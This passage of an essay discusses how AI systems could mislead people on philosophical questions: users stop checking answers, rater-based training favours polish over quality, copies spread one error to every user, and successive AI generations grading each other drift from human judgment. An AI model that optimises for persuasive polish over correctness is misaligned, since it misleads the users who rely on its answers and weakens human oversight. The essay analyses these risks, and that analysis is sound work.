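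If AI systems were bad at philosophy, people might notice and not rely on them for it. That seems roughly right for current systems. Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers, though above those of most undergraduates. These systems can still be valuable assistants. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". A professional philosopher can safely use a system this way because he can check its answers.

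The danger comes when a system improves enough that people stop checking its answers. Suppose a weak system gives 40 bad answers in 100 and users catch 90 percent of them, so four get through. A better system gives only 20 bad answers in 100, but they are more polished and users catch only half, so ten get through. Dai has a similar worry, that modest progress could give people a false sense of security.

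People may also fail to realize that a question is philosophical. A health ministry that asks an AI system to rank its programs will probably check the costs and survival figures, but it may not check how the system weighed a few more years for old people against the lives of infants, even though that weighting determines much of the ranking. When people do recognize a question as philosophical, they may disagree about whether the answer is bad, as with Newcomb's problem. People have also often voluntarily followed leaders with terrible philosophical ideas.

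How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the mistakes. Carlsmith points out that societies get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, and he regards an error as catastrophic only if it leads us permanently down the wrong path. Dai agrees that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but he fears that future technology will let them permanently lock in their current values, and that some will do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

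### Where people and AI systems differ

Several causes of human error have no close counterpart in machines. A philosopher can read only a small part of the literature. A language model trained on that literature probably wouldn't present a centuries-old view as astonishing, as Francis Crick did. It also has no career or decades of published work to defend, as Linus Pauling defended his claims about vitamin C. These differences make the stories about eminent scientists weaker evidence about AI, but this doesn't apply to von Neumann's proof, whose questionable assumption was in plain view of readers who knew the subject well.

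AI training introduces a different problem, because developers often reward answers that human raters prefer. Suppose a rater's score for an argument is its quality plus its polish, that the two are unrelated, and that polish varies twice as much as quality. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts would then typically be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in quality, but its polish would be about 4.5 of the same units above average, so only a fifth of the gain in score would come from quality. Actual training is more complicated than picking from drafts, but it also favors polish. Human philosophers benefit from being persuasive too, though nobody selects them over thousands of rounds for pleasing a particular group of readers.

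Raters might also punish good answers. In a Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and host Fin Moorhouse discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre.

Developers can copy an AI system, so they can test its judgment in ways that nobody can test a philosopher's. Carlsmith suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own ethical views, under safe conditions, to see what they conclude. Developers could start a thousand copies from slightly different points and count how many reach the same view. If the copies reach different views, the conclusion depends on small differences in the starting point, which would be a warning sign that one person's life could almost never provide. Copying also spreads errors, though. When philosophers disagree, some of them may be right, and the others can learn from them. If one system advises everybody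 and is wrong, every user gets the same wrong answer, with less disagreement to alert them.

The human evidence is least informative about systems far beyond human ability, because it includes no such minds and people might not be able to recognize good philosophy at that level. Bentham's Bulldog's plan to have each generation of AI systems grade the next is meant to get around this. On the podcast, Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. If each generation's grades correlate at 0.95 with those its predecessor would have given, and the differences are independent, then after 20 generations the correlation with the original human grades is only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Some of that drift could be philosophical progress and some could be accumulated error, and the people who gave the first grades might be unable to tell which.
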